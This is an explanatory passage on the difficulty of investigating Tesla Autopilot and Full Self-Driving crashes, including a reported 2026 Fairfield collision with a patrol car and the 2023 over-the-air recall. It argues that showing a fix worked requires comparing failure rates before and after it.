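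Investigators can find it hard to establish even whether the automation was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed this, and the car's data may settle it. If FSD was on, investigators would still have to find out whether it failed to detect the cones and flares or detected them and drove on, and why the driver-monitoring system did not wake him.

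TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two other cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before they were hit. If Autopilot was active, it may have caused the stops by braking for something that was not there, but a driver may instead have pressed the brake pedal.

A record that every car has received a software update shows only that the update was installed. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and installed the fix over the air. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it. To show that an update worked, a company needs to know how many failures occurred before and after it, and how often its cars faced the same situation in each period.
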